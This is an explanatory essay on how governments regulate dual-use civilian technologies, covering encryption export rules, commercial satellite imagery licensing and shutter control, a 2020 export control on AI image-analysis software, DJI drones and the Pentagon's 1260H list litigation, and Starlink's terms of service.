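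Some devices only encrypt, such as a box that encrypts all traffic between two telephone exchanges. Such a box does not qualify as mass-market if the manufacturer sells it to network operators under contract and helps to install it. A licence exception covers many commercial sales, but a sale to a foreign government may still need a licence. The box may belong on the munitions list if the manufacturer designed it specifically for military use.

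The app and the box may use the same algorithm and key length, but they fall under different rules because they have different functions and their makers sell them differently. The maker's description has some influence, since companies classify many products themselves, but it has to match the product. An app advertised for mechanics would presumably still be a communications product if it let any user message any other.

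Publicly available encryption source code, the subject of Bernstein's lawsuit, is now almost free of export controls. Publishers used to have to email the government the code's internet address. They now have to do this only for non-standard cryptography, according to *Commerce Eases Encryption Export Controls Reporting Requirements*, a law firm's summary.

### Did officials accept the civilian purpose?

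Clinton's memorandum gives nonmilitary use as its first reason and keeps military designs on the munitions list, which suggests that officials may have come to see encryption as a civilian product. But the government had known about the civilian uses for a long time. In 1977 it adopted the Data Encryption Standard, a 56-bit cipher from IBM, for its own sensitive but unclassified data. It also exempted banks, and in 1993 it promoted encryption for business and private use, yet it kept its restrictions on strong encryption until the end of the decade.

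Another possibility is that foreign supply made the controls futile. Trusted Information Systems had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996. Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999) found in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* that development abroad was spreading to more countries. However, a January 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the NSA found no general-purpose software with encryption from a non-American maker. The National Research Council's committee thought the controls had slowed the spread of encryption abroad, because American firms dominated the market and few foreign ones built encryption into everyday programs. It also acknowledged that the major powers used strong ciphers of their own, which American export rules could not affect.

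Commercial and political pressure fits the timing of the 1999 announcement better. The internet had created a demand for secure shopping, the House bill was advancing, and Gore needed support in Silicon Valley. The typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad and was reluctant to build a stronger version only for Americans. The American military also had a reason to want the controls relaxed. According to Diffie and Landau, it wanted to save money by buying ordinary commercial software, and the only way to get strong encryption into such software was to let companies export it.

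The civilian purpose seems to have influenced which products officials released more than when they released them. Officials freed consumer software first and kept the power to review sales to foreign governments and armies, which they probably would not have done if they had thought all control was futile.

### The dates and the lag

The United States has controlled exports of cryptography since about 1950, roughly a quarter of a century before the first public standard, the Data Encryption Standard (1977), and about 40 years before PGP (June 1991). A licence requirement therefore already applied whenever a foreign army first used either of them, so the lag between military use and regulation is negative.

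The government was slow to relax the controls. It did not let companies export strong encryption to ordinary customers with little more than a review until the rule of January 2000, 23 years after it adopted the Data Encryption Standard.

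## Commercial satellite imagery: licensed from the beginning

Companies sell satellite images to farmers, insurers, newspapers, commodity traders and armies. In the United States, the licence requirement came before the business. Congress first required private operators of imaging satellites to hold a licence in July 1984, according to OpenJurist's summary of the since-repealed law. Ikonos, the first American commercial satellite with pictures sharp enough to show a parked car, reached orbit in September 1999.

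### Why Congress required a licence

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes states responsible for what their companies do in space and requires them to authorise and supervise it, so some kind of permit for commercial imaging satellites was unavoidable.

The U.S. government had photographed the Soviet Union from orbit since 1960, so it knew from long experience what satellite pictures were good for. In a 1984 law, Congress set out to commercialise suitable remote-sensing systems (satellites that observe the ground) while "continuing to preserve our national security". Two years later a French company, SPOT Image, began selling pictures with ten-metre resolution to anyone who would pay. American forces bought some for the 1991 Gulf War, along with pictures from Landsat, the American civil satellite programme.

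Congress acknowledged the military value of a civil satellite program when it replaced the 1984 law with the *Land Remote Sensing Policy Act of 1992*, whose findings describe Landsat data as "particularly important for national security purposes". President Bush's *Statement on Signing the Land Remote Sensing Policy Act of 1992* (1992) also listed national security, along with science and the economy, among the uses of the data.

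Under the act (U.S. Code, 1996), the Secretary of Commerce may license a private system only if the applicant will comply with U.S. international obligations and national security concerns. Operators must tell the U.S. government their satellites' orbits and what data they collect, and must offer any government the unenhanced images of its own territory. The Secretary may not refuse a licence to protect an existing operator from competition.

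The job of licensing commercial imaging satellites went to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), a civil agency best known for weather forecasts. The statute made NOAA responsible for considering military uses, which a civil agency might otherwise be expected to overlook.

President Clinton's directive of March 1994 set out the details. The White House's announcement, *Foreign Access to Remote Sensing Space Capabilities* (1994), was mostly commercial in tone. It forecast a market of up to $15 billion by 2000, including digital maps and related data, and expressed the hope that defence firms would find civilian customers. The accompanying fact sheet described the government's own reconnaissance satellites as among its most valuable security assets and noted that more countries were building such satellites or trying to buy the data. Officials would look favourably on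 a system if comparable pictures were already on the world market or soon would be. In return, operators had to keep a year's record of what customers had asked their satellites to photograph, use government-approved encryption, and accept interruptions to their service.

### Resolution limits, shutter control and Israel

The resolution of a satellite picture is the width of the patch of ground that one pixel covers. A car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide takes up 8.1 square metres, so in a SPOT picture with ten-metre resolution it fills 8% of one pixel and can't be seen. At one metre, roughly the resolution Ikonos offered, the car covers about 8 pixels. It covers about 32 at half a metre and 130 at a quarter of a metre, which is enough to tell a car from a small truck. For years, American licences barred companies from selling pictures sharper than half a metre to anyone but the US government.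 In 2014 the government lowered the limit to a quarter of a metre.

"Shutter control" is the power to interrupt collection or sales over a particular place for a particular period, whereas a resolution limit applies everywhere, all the time. Under the 1994 directive, the Secretary of Defense decides when national security is at risk and the Secretary of State decides when foreign policy is. The Secretary of Commerce then orders the operator to stop, and cabinet members who disagree can appeal to the president. Because the order goes to a satellite company and not to a publisher, it mostly avoids the constitutional ban on censoring the press in advance, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *Blind Spots* (2026). The government was in a different position with Daniel Bernstein, who wanted to publish something he had written himself.

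In 1996 Congress added a special rule for Israel. The Kyl-Bingaman amendment, named after its sponsors, prohibits American companies from collecting or selling pictures of the country that are more detailed than those available from other commercial sources. For about two decades NOAA interpreted this as a limit of two metres per pixel, at which a car covers two pixels. In 2020 the agency found that foreign companies were already selling 0.4-metre pictures of Israel and changed the limit to match.

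### The 2020 rule

*U.S. Commercial Remote Sensing Policy* (2003) replaced the 1994 directive, and by the late 2010s operators complained of slow and unpredictable licensing. A draft rule in 2019 sorted systems into low and high risk. The Pentagon worried most about cameras that photograph other satellites and about radar satellites, which can take images through cloud and at night and can track targets on the ground. Breaking Defense (2020) reported that, to meet these concerns, the draft limited radar images to a resolution of 0.25 metres and banned sending radar data outside the United States. The final version dropped both limits, which The Space Review called a surprising turn in the industry's favour.

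NOAA's *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020) sorts satellites by who else sells comparable data. Tier 1 covers systems whose data are substantially the same as data available from sellers without an American licence, in practice foreign ones. Tier 2 covers systems that only other American licensees can match, and Tier 3 covers those that no other seller can match. Only data on sale counts, so images from a foreign spy satellite do not affect a system's tier.

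Suppose an American company applies to launch a satellite that takes 20-centimetre pictures for inspecting pipelines. If nobody sells comparable pictures, the satellite goes into Tier 3. The company must obey shutter-control orders, and the Defense and State Departments can ask for extra conditions lasting up to three years. If another American licensee already sells 20-centimetre pictures, the satellite starts in Tier 2, where shutter control still applies but the extra conditions do not. If a South Korean company sells them too, the satellite belongs in Tier 1, where shutter control does not apply and the applicant has little to do beyond holding the licence and reporting changes.

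The licensing rule can treat the same satellite, marketed for the same purpose of pipeline monitoring, differently depending on what competitors sell. This makes it an unusual capability test, since officials compare what a product can do with what an adversary could buy elsewhere.

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Releases New Regulations to Support U.S. Leadership* adds that the government may no longer impose new conditions after issuing a licence. The department's entry in the eCFR, the continuously updated official text of federal regulations, still listed the 2020 rule as in force in August 2026.

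### Control through the purse

The government has never formally used shutter control, according to CJR. When it wanted pictures kept from the public, it used its position as the industry's biggest customer.

In October 2001, as the war in Afghanistan began, Ikonos was the only commercial satellite that could photograph the country in high resolution. The Pentagon bought all of its available time there, for about $1.9 million in the first month. The purchase kept the images from other customers without a government order that officials might have had to defend in court.

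The 2025 interruption of Ukraine's access worked in a similar way. In March, President Trump paused aid and intelligence for Ukraine, and the United States temporarily suspended Ukraine's access to unclassified commercial pictures that the US government had paid for. The government was withdrawing access that it had provided itself, so it needed no power over the satellite companies. Ukraine's military use of the pictures was already known, since Washington had been supplying them for that purpose.

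The restrictions of 2026 are the largest so far. The American and Israeli air campaign against Iran began at the end of February. On 6 March Planet Labs, a San Francisco company whose satellites photograph most of the Earth's land every day, began delaying the release of new pictures of the Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones by four days. Five days later it extended the delay to 14 days and added Iran and allied bases to the areas covered. Planet said it made the decision after talking to experts inside and outside government, and that it wanted to keep adversaries from using the pictures for targeting.

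On 4 April the delay became indefinite and was backdated to early March. Reuters reported that Planet was complying with a US government request to all satellite imagery providers (Shakil, 2026). Planet told customers by email that the request was voluntary. A competitor, Vantor (formerly Maxar), told CJR that it had received no explicit request, but it also limited access.

No one publicly ordered the blackout or named a legal power behind it. The 2020 rule may be part of the reason. Shutter control does not apply to Tier 1 systems, and where it does apply, the government has promised to restrict the "smallest area and for the shortest period necessary". An indefinite hold over much of the Middle East would be hard to reconcile with that promise. A request has no such limits, and Planet had a commercial reason to agree, since defence and intelligence work is the fastest-growing part of its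 business and expanded by more than 50% in 2025.

People who use the pictures disagree about the government's motive. Sam Lair, of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, told CJR that a two-week delay already solves the targeting problem, and guessed that the government wanted to avoid embarrassment. The pictures had helped reporters show that an American strike had probably hit a school and killed 175 people. Lair's argument about targeting is good for trucks and ships, which move, but weaker for buildings, because a two-week-old picture still helps an attacker decide whether to hit a radar station again.

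The stronger objection to the blackout is that Iran had other sources of imagery. CJR found no evidence that Iranian forces had used pictures from any American company, and several outlets reported that Iran got imagery from China. Iranian media also published their own. *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* (Kelevitch, 2026) describes how the Washington Post used 128 Iranian pictures to document damage to at least 228 structures and pieces of equipment at 15 American military sites, after checking 109 of the pictures against public images from the European Union's Copernicus satellites. The blackout only slowed American reporters and did not hide the damage from Iran.

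Кенер's *250 000 снимков показывают масштабы разрушений в Иране* (2026) reports that in early July Planet reopened about 250,000 pictures taken since 9 March. Restrictions continued, however. In November the European Union confirmed that it was limiting pictures of the Middle East from its own public satellites to protect European interests against possible threats, according to AFP's *L’UE restreint la diffusion de ses images satellitaires au Moyen-Orient* (2026). Libnanews' *Images satellites* (2026) describes an investigation that found a 24-hour delay for Gaza and the West Bank. At the end of November, Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026) reported that Planet's limits, again at Washington's request, also covered Gaza and southern Lebanon, where the pictures help in assessing harm to civilians.

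Congress may now want firmer rules. NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026) reports that the House Intelligence Committee has asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence for a plan to regulate the whole industry, starting with the government's regular suppliers. In the same article, Kevin O'Connell, who has headed the Commerce Department's space office, objects that China could easily supply pictures of the same places. *Eyes Wide Open*, a policy paper from Georgetown University's CSET, had recommended keeping the current rules, which allow American companies to sell world-leading imagery.

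### The control on image-analysis software

Planet's satellites take far more pictures than analysts can look at, so software that finds tanks in the images is about as valuable as the cameras. The Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2020 control on such software was one of the first American export controls written for a particular use of AI.

According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2020), the agency used a temporary category created in 2012 for items that seem to need control but are not on the export list. Another firm, Hogan Lovells, thought the measure was not directly tied to the agency's wider effort to control "emerging technologies", although that effort had named AI (*U.S. imposes strict export controls on certain artificial intelligence software*, 2020).

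The wording was very narrow. Besides being specially designed for training a neural network on geospatial imagery, the software had to do all of the following:

- give the user a graphical interface for marking objects, such as vehicles or houses, as positive and negative examples
- adjust the positive examples to a common scale, colour and rotation, because a truck seen from above can point in any direction
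- train the network on the examples
- find further objects by matching their rotational pattern to that of the examples

The control covered only programs that had all of these features. An engineer could do the same work without using anything on the list by marking trucks in one general-purpose program and training the network in another. The rule also did not cover finished networks, which an army would probably prefer to software for training one. Later controls on general AI models used computing power as the trigger, which is harder to design around.

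Items in the temporary category lose that status after a year unless the agency renews it or moves them to a permanent category. The agency renewed this item's status twice, extending it to 6 January 2023. Seidel (2021) noted the first renewal. The status has probably lapsed since, because the category is meant to hold items only briefly while the government seeks agreement from other countries.

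### The dates and the lag

The licence requirement dates from July 1984, and American forces were buying commercial satellite pictures by the Gulf War of early 1991. The lag from that military use to regulation is therefore about minus six and a half years. It would be positive if measured from the first spy satellites, when the military was already interested in pictures from orbit, but there was no commercial product to regulate then.

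The software control came later in its product's life. In April 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which trained software to recognise objects in drone video. The control came nearly three years after that, and it covered only a small part of the technology at the time.

In 1984 and 1992, lawmakers assumed that satellite companies would sell to mapmakers and mining firms, and actively encouraged them to. Licensing did not depend on suspecting the companies of lying about their customers, because an image sharp enough to count lorries at a mine can also be used to count them at a barracks, whatever the seller intends. The licence therefore covered how sharp a satellite's images could be, and where and when it could take them.

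The small number of satellites also made early licensing easier. An operator needed a rocket, radio frequencies and a great deal of money, so officials could know every applicant. Licensing might have been much harder to enforce on a product that anyone could build at home, even if the government understood its military uses well.

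## Consumer drones: DJI's ban on military use and why a court called it irrelevant

Only a few companies operate imaging satellites, but millions of people own small camera drones, which they buy in electronics shops for a few hundred dollars or build from parts. Most of the ready-made ones come from DJI, a private company in Shenzhen, China, that Frank Wang founded in 2006. DJI first made flight controllers for model aircraft. In January 2013 it released the Phantom, a $679 ready-to-fly drone with four rotors, for people who wanted to take pictures from the air.

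### From hobby to battlefield

In August 2014 the jihadist group Islamic State published a video with aerial views of a Syrian army base, and analysts identified the drone as a Phantom. In eastern Ukraine that year, volunteers flew shop-bought drones to find artillery targets in the war with Russian-backed separatists.

A consumer drone can spot for artillery without modification. The pilot hovers it near the target, watches on a screen where a shell lands, and tells the gunners how far to move the next one. Wedding photographers use the same steady hover, stabilised camera and live video link. Bombing takes only a little more work, since a simple release clip can hold a 350-gram grenade.

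Islamic State bombed Iraqi troops this way during the battle for Mosul in the winter of 2016–17. General Raymond Thomas, then head of US special operations, said that Iraqi forces at one point faced 70 drones within 24 hours and that their advance nearly stopped.

Drone use grew sharply after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. In May 2023 the British think tank RUSI estimated that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month. Ukraine's prime minister, Denys Shmyhal, said the same year that his country was buying about 60% of the world's output of DJI's folding Mavic, though that is a politician's estimate. Ukrainian workshops have since built huge numbers of cheap drones that crash into their targets, as well as larger drones, some with Starlink terminals. Infantry on both sides kept using the Mavic to scout.

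### What DJI says and does about it

DJI has always said its drones are for civilian use. When an American appeals court ruled on its case in August 2026, a spokesperson said that "DJI is not a military company" and had "consistently condemned the use of our products in combat" (McNabb, 2026, *Appeals Court Partially Reverses Ruling in DJI Challenge to Pentagon Designation*). Its lawyer, Derek Shaffer, told Todd (2026) in *Litigators of the Week* that DJI "does not make and has never made drones for combat purposes" and has strict policies against such use.

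The company has also acted on its usage policy. Its drones carry geofencing software, which stops them from flying in mapped areas, and in early 2017 it added much of Iraq and Syria to the map. In March 2022 Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, asked DJI to block the drones Russian troops were using. DJI replied that it could geofence Ukraine, but this would ground Ukrainian drones too.

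On 26 April 2022, DJI suspended business in Russia and Ukraine. It later told the Pentagon that it had done so to keep its drones out of the fighting. The suspension applied to its business partners in the two countries, and drones continued to arrive through resellers elsewhere. DJI can discipline its dealers, but it has little control over soldiers who get drones from private buyers abroad.

### What governments did

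The table counts the months from Islamic State's video to each of the main official steps.

| Date | Official act | Months since August 2014 | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2017 | US Army stops using its DJI drones | 36 | Cyber vulnerabilities |
| December 2019 | Congress bars the Pentagon from buying or flying Chinese drones | 64 | Chinese equipment in the armed forces |
| December 2020 | US Commerce Department restricts exports to DJI | 76 | Surveillance and human rights in China |
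| October 2022 | Pentagon lists DJI as a "Chinese military company" | 98 | Ties to the Chinese state and military |
| July 2023 | China announces new drone export controls | 107 | Conversion of civilian drones to military use |
| December 2025 | US radio regulator stops approving new foreign-made drones | 136 | Foreign production |

The US Army was a DJI customer. Its engineers had issued more than 300 flight clearances for DJI products by 2 August 2017, when Lieutenant General Joseph Anderson ordered units to stop flying them, delete the apps and remove the batteries and storage cards. He was worried that the drones could leak data. He did not object to soldiers using a hobby product, and the order did not address other armies' use of such products. Congress wrote the ban on Chinese drones into law two years later and extended it to all federal agencies in December 2023.

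In 2020 the Commerce Department put DJI on the Entity List, so American suppliers need a licence to send it parts or software. The department's stated reason was that DJI and three other companies had enabled "wide-scale human rights abuses" in China, for instance through high-technology surveillance. It did not cite the use of drones to drop grenades over Mosul.

Export controls covered drones, but most consumer models fell below their limits. The Wassenaar Arrangement's list covers drones designed to fly beyond the pilot's sight if they can stay up for at least an hour, or if they can stay up for at least half an hour and can take off and fly stably in gusts of 46.3 kilometres an hour. The first Phantoms flew for about a quarter of an hour. The Mavic 3, released in 2021, can fly for 46 minutes, but DJI rates it for winds of up to 12 metres per second (43.2 kilometres an hour), slightly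 below the limit. China, which is not a Wassenaar member, adopted similar limits in 2015.

On 31 July 2023 China's commerce ministry announced tighter rules, saying there was a growing risk that people would convert high-performance civilian drones to military use. From September, exporters needed licences for certain engines, infrared cameras, lasers and radios, and for some consumer drones. They could not export any other civilian drone if they knew the buyer meant it for military purposes. A year later the ministry dropped the licence requirement for consumer drones and kept the end-use ban. Chinese law thus requires of every exporter roughly what DJI already asked of its dealers, and both rules depend equally on the seller knowing the buyer.

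### The Section 1260H list

In 2022 the Pentagon put DJI on its list of "Chinese military companies", which led to the court case that tested DJI's stated purpose. Section 1260H of the US defence authorisation law for 2021 requires the Secretary of Defense to publish a list of such companies operating in the United States every year. Listing does not stop shops from selling a company's products. The main consequences, according to the appeal decision, *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (Garcia, 2026), are that the company cannot contract with the Departments of Defense or Homeland Security or receive certain Energy Department grants and loans, and that its reputation suffers. The Pentagon will also have to stop buying the company's products through third parties in 2027, according to *Chinese drone maker DJI gets fresh chance to escape Pentagon's blacklist*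 (Godoy and Freifeld, 2026).

A company belongs on the list if the Chinese military owns or controls it. It also belongs there if it is a "military-civil fusion contributor to the Chinese defense industrial base". Military-civil fusion is China's policy of using civilian innovation to strengthen its armed forces. Congress wrote several alternative criteria for a "contributor", and meeting one is enough. They include:

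- receiving state help through science and technology programmes that China's military planners initiated
- having premises in an industrial zone dedicated to military-civil fusion
- advertising on Chinese military procurement platforms

The maker's stated purpose is not among the criteria. A company that sold only toys could meet the criterion about premises by renting an office in a district it covers.

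The Pentagon first listed DJI in October 2022, without notice. DJI petitioned for removal in July 2023, the Pentagon listed it again in January 2024, and DJI sued that October. In January 2025 the Pentagon listed it once more, this time giving DJI a report of its reasons with parts blacked out as classified.

### "Irrelevant"

In *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense*, Judge Paul Friedman of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for the Pentagon on 26 September 2025, although he rejected most of its case. The Pentagon had called DJI indirectly state-owned because a state investment fund bought shares in 2018, but it did not know how many, and Friedman held that ownership had to involve some control. As evidence that DJI was in a military-civil fusion zone in Xi'an, the Pentagon cited the company's new headquarters, which is in Shenzhen, more than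 1,000 miles away. It also treated DJI's help in drafting a safety standard for civilian drones as a tie to a ministry, but Friedman thought that one past collaboration was not enough.

The only ground the court upheld was that a Chinese planning agency with links to the military had recognised DJI as a National Enterprise Technology Center in December 2020. This status brings tax breaks and cash subsidies of 5 million to 15 million yuan (roughly $700,000 to $2 million). DJI objected that companies making dishwashers and sausages have the same status. Friedman answered that the status is not enough on its own, because the law also requires a company to contribute to the Chinese defence industrial base.

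Two months before the DJI ruling, Judge Friedman had decided what it means to "contribute" to China's defence industrial base, in a case brought by Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors for cars. The Pentagon wanted any dual-use product to count, while Hesai wanted the law to cover only companies that supply the military. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) held that a company contributes if its product has "substantial military application or benefit", even if the Chinese military does not buy or use it. Friedman agreed with Hesai that virtually every product has some possible military use, so the Pentagon's reading would have made the phrase meaningless. He rejected Hesai's reading partly because the Pentagon's own dictionary defines a defence industrial base by companies' "capabilities", whether or not they hold military contracts.

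Friedman's reading combines a test of a company's links to the Chinese state with a test of what its product can do. A sausage company with the same state recognition and assistance as DJI would meet the first test but stay off the list, because although soldiers probably eat its sausages, feeding people is hardly a substantial military application. DJI goes on the list because it has received that assistance and makes a product that can direct artillery. A drone maker with the same product but no ties that meet the criteria would stay off.

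DJI argued that it neither sold to militaries nor designed anything for them, and that its policies forbade combat use. Judge Friedman noted that the Pentagon had not accused DJI of designing or marketing its drones for war, but he still ruled against the company. He pointed to evidence that Russian and Ukrainian forces had modified its drones to carry small explosives. "Whether or not DJI's policies prohibit military use is irrelevant," he wrote, because the technology had military applications both in theory and in practice.

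Friedman's evidence came from Russian and Ukrainian forces' use of DJI drones, though the law is about China's defence industry. That evidence is relevant only if "contribute" refers to what a company's technology could do for the Chinese military, which is how Friedman understood it. On that reading, the use of DJI's drones by customers it had tried to cut off counted against the company.

### The appeal

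The US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit decided DJI's appeal on 14 August 2026. Garcia, writing for three judges, rejected three of DJI's four arguments.

DJI complained that it had received no warning before the listing. The constitutional right to notice applies only if the government takes away a protected interest, and DJI claimed that the stigma of being listed had shut it out of its business. The judges disagreed, citing testimony that DJI held 90% of the global consumer drone market and nearly 70% of the drone market as a whole. DJI could also have argued that listing automatically excludes it from government contracts, but it forfeited that argument by not developing it. Hesai made the argument and won with it four days later in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (Garcia, 2026).

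The court also accepted that DJI was receiving state assistance. The main evidence was a Chinese news article saying that technology centres enjoy subsidies and tax benefits. DJI replied that being eligible for a benefit is different from receiving it. The judges found the Pentagon's inference reasonable, especially as the article described many other subsidies that DJI had applied for and received. They also rejected DJI's complaint about unequal treatment.

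The appeals court sided with DJI on the finding that it contributes to China's defense industry. The Pentagon's report had a section headed "DJI Contributes to the Chinese Defense Industrial Base", but DJI could read only the heading. Friedman had not read the classified text, and had upheld the finding using arguments from the government's lawyers and facts from elsewhere in the report. Under the *Chenery* principle, a long-standing rule of American administrative law, a court may uphold an agency's decision only for the reasons the agency itself gave. The Pentagon's classified reasons might have had nothing to do with grenades or cameras. The appeals court sent the issue back to Friedman, who may now read the classified version and decide whether DJI's lawyers can see any of it.

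The appeals court overturned the analysis containing the passage that called DJI's policies irrelevant, because Friedman had supplied his own reasons. It did not discuss whether a company's usage policy matters or review the "substantial military application" test. It also left open whether the law requires a separate finding of contribution, since both sides had assumed that it does. If the law does not require one, state ties alone could put a company on the list, and DJI's usage policy would matter even less.

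DJI stayed on the list because the court had not cancelled the January 2025 listing. The Pentagon had also listed it again in June 2026, according to WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026). This time it published its reasons, as Congress by then required: DJI has links to a Chinese ministry, a state asset commission and the People's Armed Police; it has received state help, including a "Single Champion" award for leading manufacturers; and it has a connection to a military-civil fusion zone. None of these reasons mentions what the drones can do or who uses them. The appeals court noted the new reasons without deciding whether they were true or sufficient.

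### Nationality or capability?

DJI complained of unequal treatment, saying the Pentagon had singled out a company it disliked. It said Nokia Bell, Volkswagen and Nissan had the same technology-centre status and also made products with military uses, yet were not on the list. In the district court, DJI had also named the appliance maker Whirlpool.

The government argued that an agency may deal with one company without dealing with every similar one at the same time, and both courts agreed. The appeals court said that under DJI's argument, the Secretary would be "scouring the earth" for comparable companies before listing any, and that DJI had not shown that the others met the legal criteria. In the Hesai case, government lawyers had also drawn a "common-sense difference" between everyday items that soldiers happen to use and advanced technology with substantial military applications, according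 to Export Compliance Daily's *US Defends DODs Definition of Affiliation in Designating Chinese Military Companies* (2025). Friedman had found nothing in the law to exclude subsidiaries of American companies, so in principle the Pentagon could list an American firm's Chinese branch.

These answers resolve the legal complaint but do little to explain why the Pentagon singled out DJI. Volkswagen and Whirlpool are also weak comparisons, since a washing machine has little military use. Skydio, a Californian drone maker, is a better one. It sells small camera drones to police forces and openly supplies the US Army, which Washington treats as a strength. The Chinese government sanctioned Skydio in October 2024 over sales to Taiwan. Each government acted against the other country's drone maker, and DJI fared no better than Skydio despite advertising a civilian purpose.

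The latest American restrictions fit the same explanation. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must approve almost any device that emits radio waves before it can go on sale. On 22 December 2025 it added all foreign-made drones and their critical components to its Covered List, which names equipment it will not approve. Earlier entries had mostly named particular companies, such as Huawei. The new one applies regardless of which company makes the equipment, as the law firm Wiley explains in its *Covered List Roundup* (2026). A manufacturer can seek an exemption through the Departments of Defense or Homeland Security only if it commits to moving production to the United States.

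Models with existing approval could still be sold, but in July 2026 the FCC proposed banning the import and marketing of approved drones and other equipment from nine companies, including the farm-drone maker XAG, according to sUAS News' *Rupprecht Law* (2026). Owners could keep flying the drones they had. The same month, the FCC also targeted firms it suspected of selling DJI products under their own names, as Moon (2026) reports in *FCC plans to ban companies selling DJI products under other brands*. A rebranded drone has the same capabilities as the original, so in this case the FCC was plainly responding to the maker's identity.

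A further proposal in August did rely on capability. Popa (2026), in *The FCC wants to ban DJI drones it already approved*, reports that it would withdraw approval from DJI drones that carry lidar (a laser sensor that measures distances), thermal cameras or aerosol systems, on the ground that these features are "military-grade". Tom's Hardware's *FCC moves to ban LiDAR-equipped foreign drones from US* notes that the proposal could also affect the swarms used in light shows. DJI called the plan a "total reversal" (TechRadar, *DJI slams a 'total reversal' from the FCC*). Timm (2026), in the gun magazine article *The "Military-Grade" Drone Ban*, still described the rules as proposals on 1 December 2026. Timm counts seven features, any one of which would be enough to bring a drone under the rules, whatever its size or payload.

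Search-and-rescue teams use thermal cameras to find missing hikers, and soldiers use them to find enemy soldiers at night. A rule based on that capability is reasonable, but the FCC's proposal covers only foreign drones. The FCC would treat foreign drones with certain capabilities most severely, while an identical thermal camera on an American-made drone would remain acceptable.

### The dates and the lag

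The first well-documented military use of a DJI drone was in August 2014. The Army's order came three years later, but it was about data security. The first rule in the table aimed at people fighting with civilian drones was China's, in July 2023, a lag of 107 months, or almost nine years. The war in Ukraine, by then 17 months old, evidently prompted it.

American officials already knew about the problem in the summer of 2016, when the Pentagon's office for countering improvised bombs asked Congress for $20 million to deal with small drones. The government's main rules for small commercial drones, which took effect that August, came from the Federal Aviation Administration and dealt with altitude, visibility and pilots' certificates, as one would expect if a civilian label sends a product to a civil agency. Export officials had authority over military uses, but their endurance and wind limits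 left out the drones that armies were buying in bulk. Lower limits would also have covered millions of drones that people bought to take holiday pictures.

Even a perfect American export rule would have done little about drones that a Chinese company builds in Shenzhen and sells through shops in Turkey or Poland. Only the Chinese government could control them at the source, and for most of those nine years China was not a party to the wars in which they were used.

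In the United States, DJI's civilian purpose did not protect it once officials turned their attention to Chinese technology. The Pentagon first put DJI on its list of Chinese military companies in October 2022, less than six months after the company stopped doing business in Russia and Ukraine.

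## Starlink: internet access that became a military network

DJI tried to keep soldiers from using its drones, whereas SpaceX, the American rocket company run by Elon Musk, let an air force test its satellite internet service, Starlink, before households could subscribe.

Starlink runs on thousands of small satellites, most of them about 550 kilometres up. Older internet satellites orbit at 36,000 kilometres, so a request and its reply travel about 144,000 kilometres through space and take nearly half a second. The same trip through Starlink is about 2,200 kilometres and takes seven thousandths of a second, plus some time on the ground. The shorter delay is a convenience for someone reading email, but it matters a great deal to a pilot steering a drone by live video, because a drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour covers 25 metres in half a second.

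### What the licence covered

The FCC licensed the first 4,425 satellites on 29 March 2018. Its main concerns were whether SpaceX would interfere with rival satellite operators and how they would share frequencies. The FCC also asked for a fuller plan for disposing of dead satellites, after NASA raised the risk of collisions, and it considered coverage, since the first satellites would miss the far north of Alaska. It required SpaceX to launch half the constellation within six years. The FCC considered the armed forces mainly as other spectrum users, whose satellites SpaceX had to avoid disturbing.

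In December 2018 the US Air Force's research laboratory gave SpaceX a contract worth about $28 million to test military uses of Starlink. By October 2019 the Air Force had received 610 megabits a second in the cockpit of a C-12, a small transport plane. That December it connected an AC-130 gunship to the network. Starlink's public trial began only in October 2020.

The FCC kept dealing with civil questions after the war in Ukraine made Starlink's military use famous. In August 2022 it refused SpaceX $885 million in rural broadband subsidies because it doubted that Starlink could deliver the promised speeds. In December it approved 7,500 second-generation satellites after weighing interference, debris and the effect on astronomy. These decisions roughly fit the idea that a civilian product goes to a civil agency and stays there, but the FCC would have asked the same questions about a constellation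 that SpaceX openly advertised to armies, because its space licences deal with spectrum and debris.

### "Not designed or intended"

Starlink's American consumer terms describe its antennas and service as "commercial communication products" for households, schools, businesses, hospitals, aid organisations and governments, including in times of crisis. The terms state that these products are "not designed or intended for use with or in offensive or defensive weaponry" or for comparable uses. *Elon Musk says Ukraine broke Starlink rules with drone strikes* (Silverman, 2026) quoted this wording on 24 October 2026, when it was still on the company's website. The Starlink terms for France, where customers sign with an Irish subsidiary, contain the same sentence.

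Read literally, the sentence describes the product and forbids nothing. The Starlink terms for small aircraft are stricter and state that use "in connection with offensive or defensive weaponry" is "prohibited". Neither version bars soldiers from using Starlink to talk to each other, so an army can be a customer for communications but would breach the stricter terms by using the service with weapons.

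SpaceX's statement of civilian design is most useful in export control, because American arms rules depend on a product's design, not its buyer's intentions. If the State Department decided that SpaceX had designed the Starlink antenna for weapons, the company might need an arms licence even to ship one to a household in France. The statement supports the company's case for staying under the Commerce Department's lighter rules, but it can't settle the matter, since officials would also look at how the engineers developed the product and for whom.

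Under the same terms, a customer's custom modifications for military uses or military users "may transform the items" into products covered by the arms rules or the Commerce Department's rules. The customer would then need US government permission to export, support or use them abroad. SpaceX limits its own help to standard commercial support and may refuse any help with a modified kit. It has good reason to do so, because helping a foreign army operate or adapt a weapon is itself a controlled service under the arms rules, and even an engineer's email reply could count as such help.

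The terms also let SpaceX suspend service without notice if a customer breaks them, or on "a request and/or order" from a government agency. Because a request is enough, officials don't need legal power over the network, much as they didn't need it when Planet Labs withheld its images of the Middle East. Customers must also compensate Starlink for claims that arise from their use of the service.

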